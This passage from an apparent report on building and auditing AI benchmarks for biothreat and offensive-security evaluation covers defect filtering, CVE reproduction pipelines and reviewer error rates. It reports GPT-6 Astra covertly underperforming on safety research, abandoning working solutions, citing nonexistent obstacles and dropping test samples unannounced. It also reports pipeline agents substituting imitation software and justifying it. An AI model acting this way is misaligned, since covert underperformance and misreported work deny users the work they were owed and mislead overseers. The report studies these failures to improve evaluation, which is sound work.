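None of these filters tests whether an item would matter to an attacker. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, made relevance central to their filtering for the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. They began with over 7,000 candidate prompts and kept 1,010. They removed duplicates, prompts that failed general quality control and prompts judged unable to reveal uplift, which is the extra help a model gives compared with other sources of information.

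The project's plan relied on people, so the low yield isn't evidence about machine drafting. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) planned to offer writers incentives for prompts that would reveal uplift, have participants play attackers in simulations, and take suitable prompts from existing tests. They also planned to try each prompt on search tools that don't use language models. A model that answered a prompt these tools couldn't easily answer would be providing uplift.

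The team had already filtered for relevance when it prepared the questions behind the prompts. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. Project researchers removed those that were easy to answer without AI, merged equivalent ones, and set aside questions about terrorism in general, such as how to communicate secretly, leaving 1,361.

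A developer could also use the search test on machine drafts. People without specialist training could check whether a search turns up an answer, but they may not be able to tell whether the answer is right. The result can go out of date when someone publishes the missing information.

This filtering didn't check any answer keys, because the 1,010 prompts have none. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, explain that leaving them out makes the set less hazardous. Experts instead grade the answers a model gives to the prompts. In a trial with one model, 15 experts each received roughly 200 to 400 answers to grade. A developer would have to repeat this grading for every new model, whereas an expert has to check an answer key only once.

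### How many defects get through

The earlier example had 2,000 drafts, of which 300 were defective. If a filter flags 80% of the defective drafts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, experts receive 240 defective drafts and 170 sound ones, 410 in all. The other 1,590 drafts go into the test unread by experts, and 60 of them, or 3.8%, are defective.

In general, with *N* drafts, a defect rate *d*, a share *c* of defects that the filter flags and a share *w* of sound items that it wrongly flags:

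items sent to experts = *N*[*dc* + (1 − *d*)*w*]

defect rate among unflagged items = *d*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *w*)]

Other rates give very different results (all of them are only for illustration):

| Defect rate in drafts | Defects flagged | Sound items flagged | Sent to experts | Defects among unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 10% | 410 | 60 of 1,590 (3.8%) |
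| 15% | 90% | 10% | 440 | 30 of 1,560 (1.9%) |
| 15% | 50% | 10% | 320 | 150 of 1,680 (8.9%) |
| 15% | 80% | 46% | 1,022 | 60 of 978 (6.1%) |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 620 | 120 of 1,380 (8.7%) |

The fourth row assumes that the filter disagrees with 46% of correct virology keys, as a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level would. More than half the drafts then go to experts, so the filter saves much less work on the hard items that developers need most. Workload alone is a poor measure of success, because the filter in the third row sends the fewest items to experts only by missing half the defects.

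High precision helps little if the filter flags few drafts. If it flagged only 50 of the 2,000 drafts with 84% precision, it would find 42 defects and leave 258 among the other 1,950, so the defect rate would fall only from 15% to 13.2%.

Experts also miss some of the defects the filter sends them. If they caught 80% of defects and wrongly rejected 5% of sound items, as in the earlier example, they would overlook 48 of the 240 flagged defects. With the 60 that the filter missed, that would leave 108 defects among about 1,800 finished items, or 6.0%. If the same experts had read all 2,000 drafts, the rate would have been 3.6%, but they would have had five times as many drafts to read.

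### When the checker makes the same mistakes as the drafter

The 80% catch rate in these calculations is only useful if it applies to the mistakes the drafting model makes. Two models trained on similar text may have learned the same false claim about how a virus grows, so that when one writes it into an answer key, the other accepts it. Suppose half of the 300 defects are mistakes of this kind, which the checker never flags, and it catches 80% of the rest. It then finds 120 and misses 180, so the defect rate among unflagged items is 10.5% instead of 3.8%.

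Adding more checkers may not help much. If three checkers each missed 20% of the defects independently, only 0.8% would get past all three, or about two of the 300. Together, they would also flag 27% of the sound items. But if all three share the drafter's false beliefs, the 150 shared mistakes stay in the set however many such models the developer adds.

CyberMetric provides a small example of how repeatable a model's mistakes can be. Tihanyi and colleagues gave the 80-question version to 30 people, and two beginners did suspiciously well. Those two had used GPT-3.5, and 92% of their wrong answers matched GPT-3.5's.

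Different models share fewer mistakes, but Truong and colleagues warn that many have training data and design in common, which can correlate their mistakes and hide subtle faults. GPT-3.5, which drafted CyberMetric's questions, came from OpenAI, as did two of the three models that checked the answer keys. They were stronger than GPT-3.5 and must have corrected some of its mistakes, but nobody measured how many they shared with it.

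A good source text reduces the problem. GPT-3.5 drafted all 10,000 CyberMetric questions but later answered only 80% of them correctly. It had the source when it wrote the questions but not when it answered them, which is why many of the answer keys were more accurate than its own knowledge. Items on unwritten laboratory skills have no such source, so for these it makes sense to choose checkers from other companies and rely less on their agreement.

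### Whether the checker makes an effort

A model may also be able to find a fault and still do the job badly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the user. According to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, staff had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist.

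OpenAI then tested GPT-6 Astra on pairs of coding tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the two versions of each task had the same technical content and differed only in the names, comments and documentation, which presented the work as either safety or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

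Most of the gap remained when OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra openly refused or privately decided to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI removed every run in which Astra's reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research.

Excessive caution is a problem for test makers, and a model that reviews items about pathogens or exploits has many reasons for ethical doubt. IT之家 describes cases in which Astra removed some test samples from safety evaluations without clearly telling the user why, and the Russian business outlet Инк mentions that Astra left out a source describing violence. In triage, the same behavior could remove the items closest to the threat. A developer might also tell the checker to be careful, and in OpenAI's tests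 such an instruction made the gap 50% larger.

These were coding tasks, so they don't show how much worse Astra would be at reviewing test items. A developer can measure that by planting similar faults in hazardous and harmless items and comparing how many the model finds in each. The developer should also require a verdict on every item, so that a missing verdict is easy to notice.

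## Tasks that can be checked by running them

Running a task avoids much of this trouble, because the outcome doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Offensive security therefore seems to escape the shortage of experts. A script can confirm that a flaw is present before a fix and gone after it, without any security expertise.

### Before and after the fix

The check needs a vulnerable program, a fix and two sets of tests. Functional tests confirm that the program does its normal job. Security tests attempt the attack and pass only if it fails. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, write the conditions as follows, where *P* is the vulnerable program, *P* + Δ is the same program with the fix, 1 means that the tests pass and 0 means that they fail:

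| | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix (*P*) | 1 | 0 |
| After the fix (*P* + Δ) | 1 | 1 |

In the toy web shop with the weak administrator password, customers can place orders and the security test can log in as the administrator. After someone sets a strong password, customers can still place orders but the security test can no longer log in. The functional tests check that orders still work, because switching off the shop would also stop the attack.

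These four results rule out a nonexistent flaw, a fix that doesn't work, a fix that breaks the program, and a grader that always gives the same verdict. But a ten-line imitation of the shop would produce the same results, and so would a "security test" that only searched the shop's files for the old password instead of trying to log in.

### How CVE-Factory builds a task

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, measured how often such things happen. Their system turns CVE records, the public catalogue entries for known vulnerabilities, into complete tasks. A record usually contains a short description and some links, whereas a task needs running software, tests and a working fix. AI agents do the work in six stages:

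1. An agent collects technical details from the linked pages and stops if there is too little information.
2. Another agent writes the task description, the tests and a reference fix.
3. A third builds the environment without seeing the tests or the fix, so it can't arrange the environment to produce the expected results.
4. A script checks that the security test fails and the functional test passes. If they don't, an agent gets up to three attempts to repair the task.
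5. The script applies the fix and checks that both tests pass, again with a limited number of repairs.
6. A final agent looks for imitation software, tests that don't attack anything and leaked answers. The script then runs the whole check again.

The agents can't declare their own work finished, because the scripts' results determine whether each stage is complete. The process takes 48 minutes on average, compared with the 5 to 24 hours that experts report.

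In the resulting repair tasks, the model under test receives a user's bug report and has to fix the flaw without breaking the program, so its score is mainly evidence of defensive skill. A developer could reuse the environments for attack tasks, but would need a different grader that recognizes any successful attack, and someone would have to check that grader too.

The team rebuilt 215 vulnerabilities for which security experts had already made tasks by hand, then ran each version's fixes against the other version's tests, in the other version's environments. CVE-Factory's fixes passed the experts' tests in 205 of 215 cases (95.35%). The experts' fixes passed CVE-Factory's tests in 96.13% of cases, but that figure excludes cases where the team judged CVE-Factory's tests to be stricter.

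Those exclusions could be important. When the team ran CVE-Factory's tests on the experts' unfixed environments, the tests worked in only 54.88% of cases. Luo, Zhang and colleagues attribute the entire shortfall to the tests' higher standards, with 16.03% due to stricter security criteria and 29.09% to tests that need the complete system rather than one module. They give a good example, in which the experts' fix covered Unix but not Windows and CVE-Factory's test covered both. But an AI agent made the broader comparison of test quality, rating 73.91% of CVE-Factory's tests as equal to or better than the experts' and the rest as worse.

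The 215 cases were also favorable, because experts had already shown that each could be reproduced and all came from GitHub projects in three programming languages.

### What people found among the reported successes

The harder trial used 554 vulnerabilities published between May and December 2025. CVE-Factory reported success on 499 of them. People then checked every reported success against three criteria:

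- The vulnerable software comes from an official source and isn't an imitation.
- The test triggers the flaw by actually running the attack.
- The fix repairs the vulnerable code. Upgrading to a safe version or disabling the feature doesn't count.

Of the 499 tasks, 187 (37%) failed this check:

| Fault | Tasks | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation software, original unavailable | 42 | The project had disappeared or required payment, so an agent wrote a substitute |
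| Imitation software, original available | 52 | An agent wrote a substitute anyway |
| Static test | 51 | The test searched the source code for certain text |
| Leaked fix | 24 | The environment gave away the fix |
| Invalid fix | 8 | The reference fix didn't properly repair the flaw |
| Bypassed interface | 5 | The test skipped the part of the program that users interact with |
| Invalid test | 5 | The test was faulty in some other way |
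| Total | 187 | |

A static test is a serious fault in a repair task because it can reject a correct fix that is worded differently and accept a change that alters the text but leaves the flaw in place.

The paper's headline success rate of 66.2% is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The 312 tasks that passed are 62.5% of the 499 successes the system reported and 56.3% of all 554 attempts. The paper says the rate excludes cases that were objectively impossible to reproduce, but it doesn't show the calculation. One calculation that gives 66.2% is 312 out of 471, the number of attempts left after removing 42 with unavailable software, 35 that failed because of limitations in the team's own parsing scripts, and 6 stopped by outside problems such as network timeouts. If the team got its figure this way, leaving out the 35 was generous, because those were failures of the system itself. The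 paper also gives the total number of vulnerabilities as 454 in the introduction and 554 in the experiments section. The larger number must be right, since 454 is less than the number of successes the system reported.

For a test maker, the 37% matters more, because it is the share of faulty tasks among those that had passed every automatic check. The 42 tasks whose software was unavailable should be counted in that figure, because the system delivered imitations when it should have reported that it couldn't build them. Experts found defects in 15% of CSEBenchmark's questions, which had been through almost no filtering. The standards differ, but the comparison is a reason not to assume a task is sound because it runs.

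### Why the built-in checker missed these faults

The final agent had explicit instructions to find and fix imitation software and static tests. Luo, Zhang and colleagues traced most of its misses to decisions in the early stages. In one case, the first agent noted that it had selected a single file "due to repository complexity". In another, it chose an imitation because it considered the source program too complex. Later agents worked from these notes, and the final agent sometimes repeated the justification when it should have rejected the task.

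The team then tried using a separate model, prompted to audit tasks, as a judge. The first version made 16 false positives in 70 cases, mainly because it also accepted the earlier agents' justifications. For the second version, the team added ten categories of fault, worked examples and an instruction to ignore any defense of the task. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on all 500 vulnerabilities in a further comparison.

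That would be an excellent result if the 500 cases were new to the judge's designers. The paper doesn't say whether they were separate from the cases used to develop the categories and examples, or whether the human reviewers reached their verdicts before seeing the judge's. The team had already classified the faults in the 499 reported successes, and the two totals are so close that the sets may overlap heavily.

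If the 500 cases were new and the human verdicts independent, finding no disagreements would put the true disagreement rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If 37% of those tasks were faulty, the judge would have caught all of about 185 faults, which would put its miss rate below about 1.6%. But if the team had adjusted the prompt until the judge handled these same cases, the perfect score would be weak evidence of how it would do on the next batch. Testing the judge on a few hundred new tasks would settle whether it is that accurate, provided that people recorded their verdicts first.

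### Whether an attack works a second time

Three related systems reproduce attacks rather than build repair tasks, which brings them closer to what an offensive-security test needs. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents one of them, CVE-GENIE, which reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per vulnerability. In earlier trials, a success typically cost about $2 and took about 18 minutes, while failures averaged up to $4 and 35 minutes, so the team stopped any attempt that reached $5 or 45 minutes.

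CVE-GENIE's 428 successes were counted by its own automated checks, so they are comparable to CVE-Factory's 499 rather than to the 312 that survived manual checking. CVE-GENIE does have more internal review, since it pairs agents that build things with critic agents that review the results. On 15 vulnerabilities that the full system reproduced reliably, removing the critics cut the successes to 8 and raised false reproductions by 47%, which matches the other 7 of the 15.

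The critics were better at rejecting bad work than at getting it corrected. They usually got small faults fixed in one round, but when an agent had built an imitation of the software, it remained after five rounds of feedback. The critics also improved some graders. One early grader confirmed a crash by searching the output for the error's name, which any program could print. The revised grader checked which version of the software was installed and whether the error came from inside the vulnerable library.

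*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) describes TAILOR, in which a separate verifier examines the evidence instead of relying on the attacking agent's report of success. The verifier also looks for a control that rules out normal behavior. For example, if the agent claims that an attack lets one user read another's data, the verifier needs evidence that the application normally refuses such a request. TAILOR reproduced 112 of 200 vulnerabilities at an average cost of $2.79. In the 85 cases where both the agent and the verifier gave a verdict, the verifier rejected five of the agent's claimed successes.

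The team also replayed saved attacks, and 36 of 51 claimed effects appeared again. The system withheld three more replays because their scripts contained unsafe commands. The 15 claims whose replays failed weren't necessarily false, because some attacks depend on a logged-in session or on earlier steps that a replay may not restore. But a test item has to work every time a developer tests a new model. TAILOR can accept a reproduction on saved evidence alone, but a test maker should also require a successful replay.

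*Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) reports reproducing 71 of 102 vulnerabilities. Seven of the 71, about 10%, needed brief human help, and in four a person had to confirm that the attack had worked. Two cases show why a script may not be enough. In one, the attack succeeded, but the automatic tests missed it because its effect appeared only in a tool that detects memory errors. In the other, a Linux distribution had already repaired the software but kept an old-looking version number, so the target looked vulnerable, but the attack failed until the team installed the original version.

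The 10% isn't directly comparable to CVE-Factory's much higher 37%. It counts cases in which the pipeline got stuck and a person had to step in, while the 37% comes from checking tasks that seemed finished. Lotfi and colleagues warn that a model can "simulate" success, which a count of requests for help would miss.

### Testing the grader

The before-and-after check tests the grader on only one correct solution and one unsolved task, but models will submit many other things. *VerifierBench* (2026) uses four groups of test cases: the reference solution, valid variants of it, ordinary errors such as partial solutions, and attempts to cheat the grader, such as faking a signal of success. Each case has a "pass" or "fail" label before any grader runs, so the grader's output can't influence the label.

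For an attack task on the toy web shop, the reference solution logs in with the weak password and submits the flag from the administrator's page. A valid variant might get the same flag with a different browser tool. An ordinary error would be submitting a customer's name, and a faked success would be submitting the words "flag found" without the flag itself.

Valid alternative fixes are easy to overlook. Some of the experts' fixes failed CVE-Factory's tests because the tests were written for a different repair strategy. A model that used the experts' strategy would also fail, and its score would understate its ability.

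Luo, Huang and colleagues built such checks into the admission rules for SecProbe, a set of 353 machine-built repair tasks. On the grader's 100-point scale, the reference version must score exactly 100, and every deliberately broken version must score 80 or less. The vulnerable program given to the tested model must pass its functional tests and score between 15 and 75. An AI reviewer can ask for changes, but a fixed program determines whether the task enters the set, so a persuasive argument cannot get a failing task admitted. If a task fails, agents have up to ten rounds to repair it, but they may not weaken the tests. The software then rebuilds the finished task in a clean environment and grades it again.

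### Answers known by construction

Another advantage of SecProbe over CVE-Factory is that its agents write the software and plant the flaws themselves, so nobody has to recover the answer from an incomplete public record. However, the test is less realistic, because all 353 programs were made for it and would fail CVE-Factory's first criterion. Invented software can still be a reasonable choice, since it can't already be in a model's training data, but success on it is weaker evidence about attacks on real systems.

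Biologists can do something similar with data. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in which an AI agent analyzes genetic sequencing data, for example to identify the organisms in a wastewater sample. Some of the data are real, and the team established the answers with accepted methods or published literature. Other data are simulated with software that generates artificial reads, the short stretches of sequence that a sequencing machine produces. The task's builder chooses the organisms the reads come from, and so knows what is in the sample without analyzing it.

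A program then grades the answers by fixed rules. It accepts a number within a set tolerance, or a list that overlaps enough with the correct one. The overlap is the number of entries that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct list has three organisms and the answer contains two of them plus a wrong one, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

Even when a task can be checked by running it, the question has to match how the data were made. Suppose a team simulates a sample in which 10% of the reads come from baker's yeast and 90% from a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The yeast genome is about 2.6 times as long, so each yeast cell contributes more reads, and yeast makes up only about 4% of the cells. If the team then asks for the "abundance" of yeast, both 10% and 4% are defensible answers. Running the simulation won't reveal this ambiguity,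 but a biologist would probably notice it. Bhasin and colleagues had domain experts review every task before including it.

They also had to remove clues from the data. Agents could often identify the organism from a filename, a header or a leftover database number, and give the expected answer without doing the analysis. A simulated sample with a revealing filename fails to test the intended skill even if its answer key is correct.

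This approach covers only part of biosecurity. Bhasin and colleagues used only tasks with a single objective answer, and they say much of real surveillance depends on judgment calls with no agreed method. Troubleshooting at the lab bench is even harder to simulate.

### What experts still have to judge

Running a task can replace much of the work of checking its answer key. Experts still need to check whether the task is realistic and relevant, and whether it allows shortcuts. Realism was the largest problem in CVE-Factory, where half of the rejected tasks used imitation software. A reviewer can often check for this fairly directly by finding out where the software came from and whether the test attacks it through an interface that a real attacker could reach.

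Relevance is harder to check, because automatic checking favors tasks that are easy to run. CVE-Factory selected its recent vulnerabilities with a scoring system that added points for software that runs easily in an isolated Linux environment and subtracted 50 points for device firmware and 30 for operating systems. The resulting benchmark contains many website plugins. CVE-GENIE's success rates were also uneven, at 73% for code libraries and 18% for desktop applications. If a developer is worried about attacks on industrial controllers, such a set could miss that threat even if every task runs perfectly. An expert therefore has to review the whole collection as well as the individual tasks.

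Watching a model attempt a task helps reveal shortcuts. *EvoProbe* did this for its machine-drafted attack tasks. It first confirmed that each environment started and that the scoring worked, then dropped any task on which a designated model got full marks. This second step probably removed some tasks with obvious shortcuts but would keep a task that nobody could solve. AI agents therefore read the records of trial runs to judge whether each task was solvable and whether it had an unintended shortcut. People verified the findings and made the final decision.

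The team kept 66 of 169 candidates. It planned to keep exactly one task per category from each drafting model in each round, so the other 103 were not necessarily defective.

A trial run of the web shop would show whether the model logged in as the administrator or found the flag in a file that anyone could open. But it would reveal only the shortcuts that the trial model took, and a stronger model may find others. When a new model's score jumps, an expert should read some of its successful runs before anyone concludes that it is better at hacking than earlier models.

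## How often expert reviewers are wrong

All of these checks rely at some point on an expert's verdict. The example with 2,000 drafts assumed that experts catch 80% of defects, but test makers rarely measure the actual rate. Some researchers have hidden claims they already knew to be right or wrong among the ones specialists were checking, and others have rechecked questions that specialists had already approved. Both groups found many mistakes.

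### Specialists and a hidden test

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check long research reports written by AI systems. The specialists were PhD students in fields such as public health, environmental engineering and control theory, and each had published as first author in the area they checked. Each specialist proposed the research questions and chose the three reports they felt most confident judging. They then decided whether the scientific literature supported each of about 40 claims per report.

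About a quarter of the claims were seeded items, which the team already knew to be true or false. The finished test set has 143 seeded items, of which 120 are false. To make a false claim, the team changed a real sentence from a report. For example, one edit swapped the findings of two cited papers, and another changed "one per 1,000" bacterial cells to "one in every 300". The specialists knew that the batch contained hidden checks and that they would get full pay only if they passed them.

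The experts in Huang and colleagues' study classified only 87 of the 143 seeded claims correctly (60.8%), despite reporting high confidence. Because 120 of the claims were false, an expert who marked every claim as false without reading it would have scored 84%. The study doesn't give separate results for true and false claims, but the totals imply that the experts caught between 53% of the false claims, if they accepted all 23 true ones, and 73%, if they rejected every true one.

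These totals would also fit reviewers who catch 54% of false claims and wrongly reject 5% of true ones. At those rates, reviewers would miss 138 of the 300 defects in the 2,000 drafts, and 7.9% of the accepted items would be defective instead of 3.6%.

The specialists checked claims in reports rather than test items, and their fields weren't hazardous. A single difficult claim could take hours to trace through the literature, whereas many test items are easier to check. But the specialists could look such claims up, which often isn't possible for unwritten laboratory skills. More senior reviewers might not have done better. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that faculty members often missed fine details. Even a small mismatch in specialty made reviewers slower and less accurate, and second reviewers from a neighboring specialty often deferred to the first.

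### Judging evidence from AI agents

Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent check the same claims. Where its verdict differed from the expert's, the agent submitted its own with evidence. The expert compared the two cases and changed the original verdict only if the agent's case was stronger. The team repeated this with two better agents. Accuracy rose from 60.8% in the unaided round to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. By the last round, the experts were catching at least 89% of the false claims.

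Some of this gain could come from deference, because an expert who simply copies an accurate agent also becomes more accurate. Huang and colleagues report how often verdicts changed, and their percentages work out to these numbers of claims, which match the first round with an agent:

| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Expert's final verdict | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
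| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Total | | | 143 |

The experts went from 87 correct verdicts to 115, a gain of 28. If they had always copied the agent, they would have had 104, a gain of 17. So deference could explain about 60% of the improvement, but the rest required them to tell good evidence from bad. In the 63 cases where expert and agent disagreed, the expert's final verdict was correct 51 times.

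The procedure did not catch the 16 claims that both got wrong, because only disagreements led to a review. Like triage by other models, it can't catch a mistake that everyone shares.

The paper has no similar breakdown for the later rounds, so it's harder to say what happened in them. The last agent agreed with 87% of the finished benchmark's verdicts, so by then experts might have done nearly as well by copying its verdicts as by judging them. That figure is somewhat circular, since the agent's own evidence helped settle the benchmark's verdicts. The experts also saw the same claims in every round, and no comparison group took a second look without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

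The method would need changes for hazardous items. The better agents searched Google, and a developer can't send the contents of a secret bioweapons test to a public search engine.

### Two audits of Humanity's Last Exam

People wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and reviewers with graduate degrees approved them. Writers competed for $500,000 in prizes and were told to submit only questions that leading models answered incorrectly. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that reviewers were told to spend no more than five minutes checking each rationale. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, confirm in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that they didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution in full.

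In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using its own literature-search agent and independent experts, it found that 29% of the answers (plus or minus 3.7 points) conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. Ríos adds that the literature supported about half of the answers and that another fifth were open to interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key gave oganesson, but laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, and it may not be a gas. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted version.

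The exam makers' own estimates are lower. They had students from leading US universities fully solve samples of the questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the whole exam and about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health.

The makers' figure was 18%, compared with FutureHouse's 29%, and most of the difference seems to come from the counting rule. The makers used several reviewers and let the question's author respond to objections. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. When the makers counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected, their figure rose to 25%.

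They give two more reasons. Some questions draw on the writer's own experiments, so an outsider may find nothing in the literature to support a correct answer. Others ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but some outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be correct without any options.

The makers benefit from a low estimate, and question writers may defend wrong answers persuasively. But the makers' reviewers also found that a lone objector can be mistaken, so 29% is probably somewhat too high. Even at 18%, nearly one in five approved answers was open to serious objection. Machine-drafted items lack one of the makers' safeguards, because the model that wrote the question has no laboratory experience to draw on when answering an objection.

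### Re-grading physics benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. The audit used two procedures. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, both written by specialists, one expert per question outlined an approach before reading any reference solution, then checked the question and answer and repaired them where possible.

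For the other four, PhD students reviewed only the 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. They saw the question, the key, the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, then decided what had gone wrong. The question or key was defective in 143 cases, and the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95. For example, one grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. The model was at fault in the remaining 12 cases, or 4.8%.

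| Benchmark | Questions considered | Defective questions found | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 202 | 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

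The 86 defective questions make up 43% of the text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, far above the makers' figure of 15.4% defective for the whole exam. The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the questions that the model had passed. But the physics reviewers also counted a question as defective if it left out an assumption that the answer depended on, and the question's author had no chance to reply.

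The higher score on this part of the exam comes almost entirely from deleting those 86 questions. The model averaged about 96 accepted answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 afterwards. If reviewers mistook some difficult but sound questions for defective ones, the new score is too high.

Two expert reviewers checked 196 of the 250 questions and chose different explanations for 56 of them. At least one reviewer must have been wrong each time, so at least 14% of their individual verdicts were wrong. A third review settled each disagreement, but the other 54 of the 250 questions had only one reviewer.

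On CritPt, the team couldn't see the official answers, so its experts derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against these before anyone repaired a question, so most of the increase came from the new answers and grading. The experts were allowed to use AI tools, which could have made their answers more like the model's. This is less worrying in light of a separate audit cited by Ansari and colleagues, in which Anthropic found that its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% after experts had corrected 31 of the CritPt questions.

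### Measuring reviewers with seeded items

A developer can measure how often its own reviewers miss defects by hiding deliberately flawed items in their batches. The simplest method is to take an item that several experts have confirmed and give it one defect. In the PCR question with the missing enzyme, the developer could change the key to a plausible wrong answer, or remove the temperature, which would leave two possible answers. Each kind of defect needs its own examples, because a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong keys may overlook a question that is irrelevant to the threat.

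A language model can plant the defects, but someone has to check them. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of error detection in scientific papers, used two models to insert errors into machine-learning papers. People judged 90% of one model's insertions and 97% of the other's to be real errors. If the rest had been used to test reviewers, a reviewer who rightly accepted those passages would have lost points. Huang and colleagues checked every planted error by hand and later showed the experts how they had made the seeded items. The experts confirmed 99.3% of the verdicts.

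The batch also needs seeded items that are sound. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

The number of planted defects determines how precise the measurement is. For a true sensitivity *s* and *n* planted defects, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

If the true sensitivity is 80%, the margins have these effects on the 2,000-draft example:

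| Planted defects | Margin of error | Sensitivity range | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 64–96% | 0.8–6.2% |
| 50 | ±11 points | 69–91% | 1.6–5.4% |
| 100 | ±8 points | 72–88% | 2.2–4.9% |
| 250 | ±5 points | 75–85% | 2.7–4.4% |

So 25 planted defects are too few to show much about a team's error rate. A useful estimate takes about 100, and few developers could have a single reviewer check that many. If 14 reviewers each checked 14 planted defects, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for the group but 21 for each reviewer. The group's margin should be somewhat wider in practice, because one weak reviewer can affect many results. Huang and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by treating each report, rather than each claim, as the independent unit.

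Planted defects can be easier to find than natural ones. An edited answer key may contradict the explanation that follows it, and a planted error can't be one that the whole field believes, because the person planting it must know the truth. Planted defects can also be harder to find, since Huang and colleagues designed theirs to be subtle, and a reviewer would have to open two papers to notice that someone had swapped their findings.

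*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence of how often people miss natural errors, in this case statements that a source text doesn't support. The researchers started with 1,627 errors based on earlier human annotations. They then used a language model to suggest others and checked its suggestions themselves, which brought the total to 2,131. The original list therefore contained at most 76% of the errors, even though annotators could find them by comparing two texts.

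A developer can get seeded items with natural defects by saving the original versions of items that reviewers have corrected. The 384 wrong keys in CSEBenchmark would be useful for this, but they would make the test a little too easy because reviewers have already caught every one of them.

### Trusting a fluent draft

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Machine-drafted items seem likely to trigger it because they usually come with a confident explanation of the answer key. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes earlier research in which people under a heavy mental load were more likely to skip their own checks, and notes that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct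 a wrong one when doing so took extra effort.

Experts may be less susceptible to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias used domain experts doing work that fitted their jobs. Three of the nine did too, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

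The DeepFact results fit this pattern. When the agent contradicted a correct verdict, it misled the experts in only 4 of 23 cases (17%). But the experts had already recorded their own verdicts, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. That evidence also supports blind answering. Ansari and colleagues showed students an AI-written review before the students had decided anything, and didn't measure its influence, so when two students agreed, both may have been following the review.

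Reviewers can also be biased against text they believe is AI-written. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found in experiments with German theses that evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written, even when the labels were false. A developer could mix human-written items into the batch and remove all authorship labels, so that reviewers don't trust or reject an item because of its source.

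### Long batches

There is less evidence on fatigue. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues found that reviewers concentrated well on the first several claims but less well as long sessions went on, though they don't say by how much. They then selected the most important and doubtful claims for review and let reviewers save their work and return later. Ansari and colleagues asked each student for 30 reviews and allowed up to 15 skips for questions outside their expertise.

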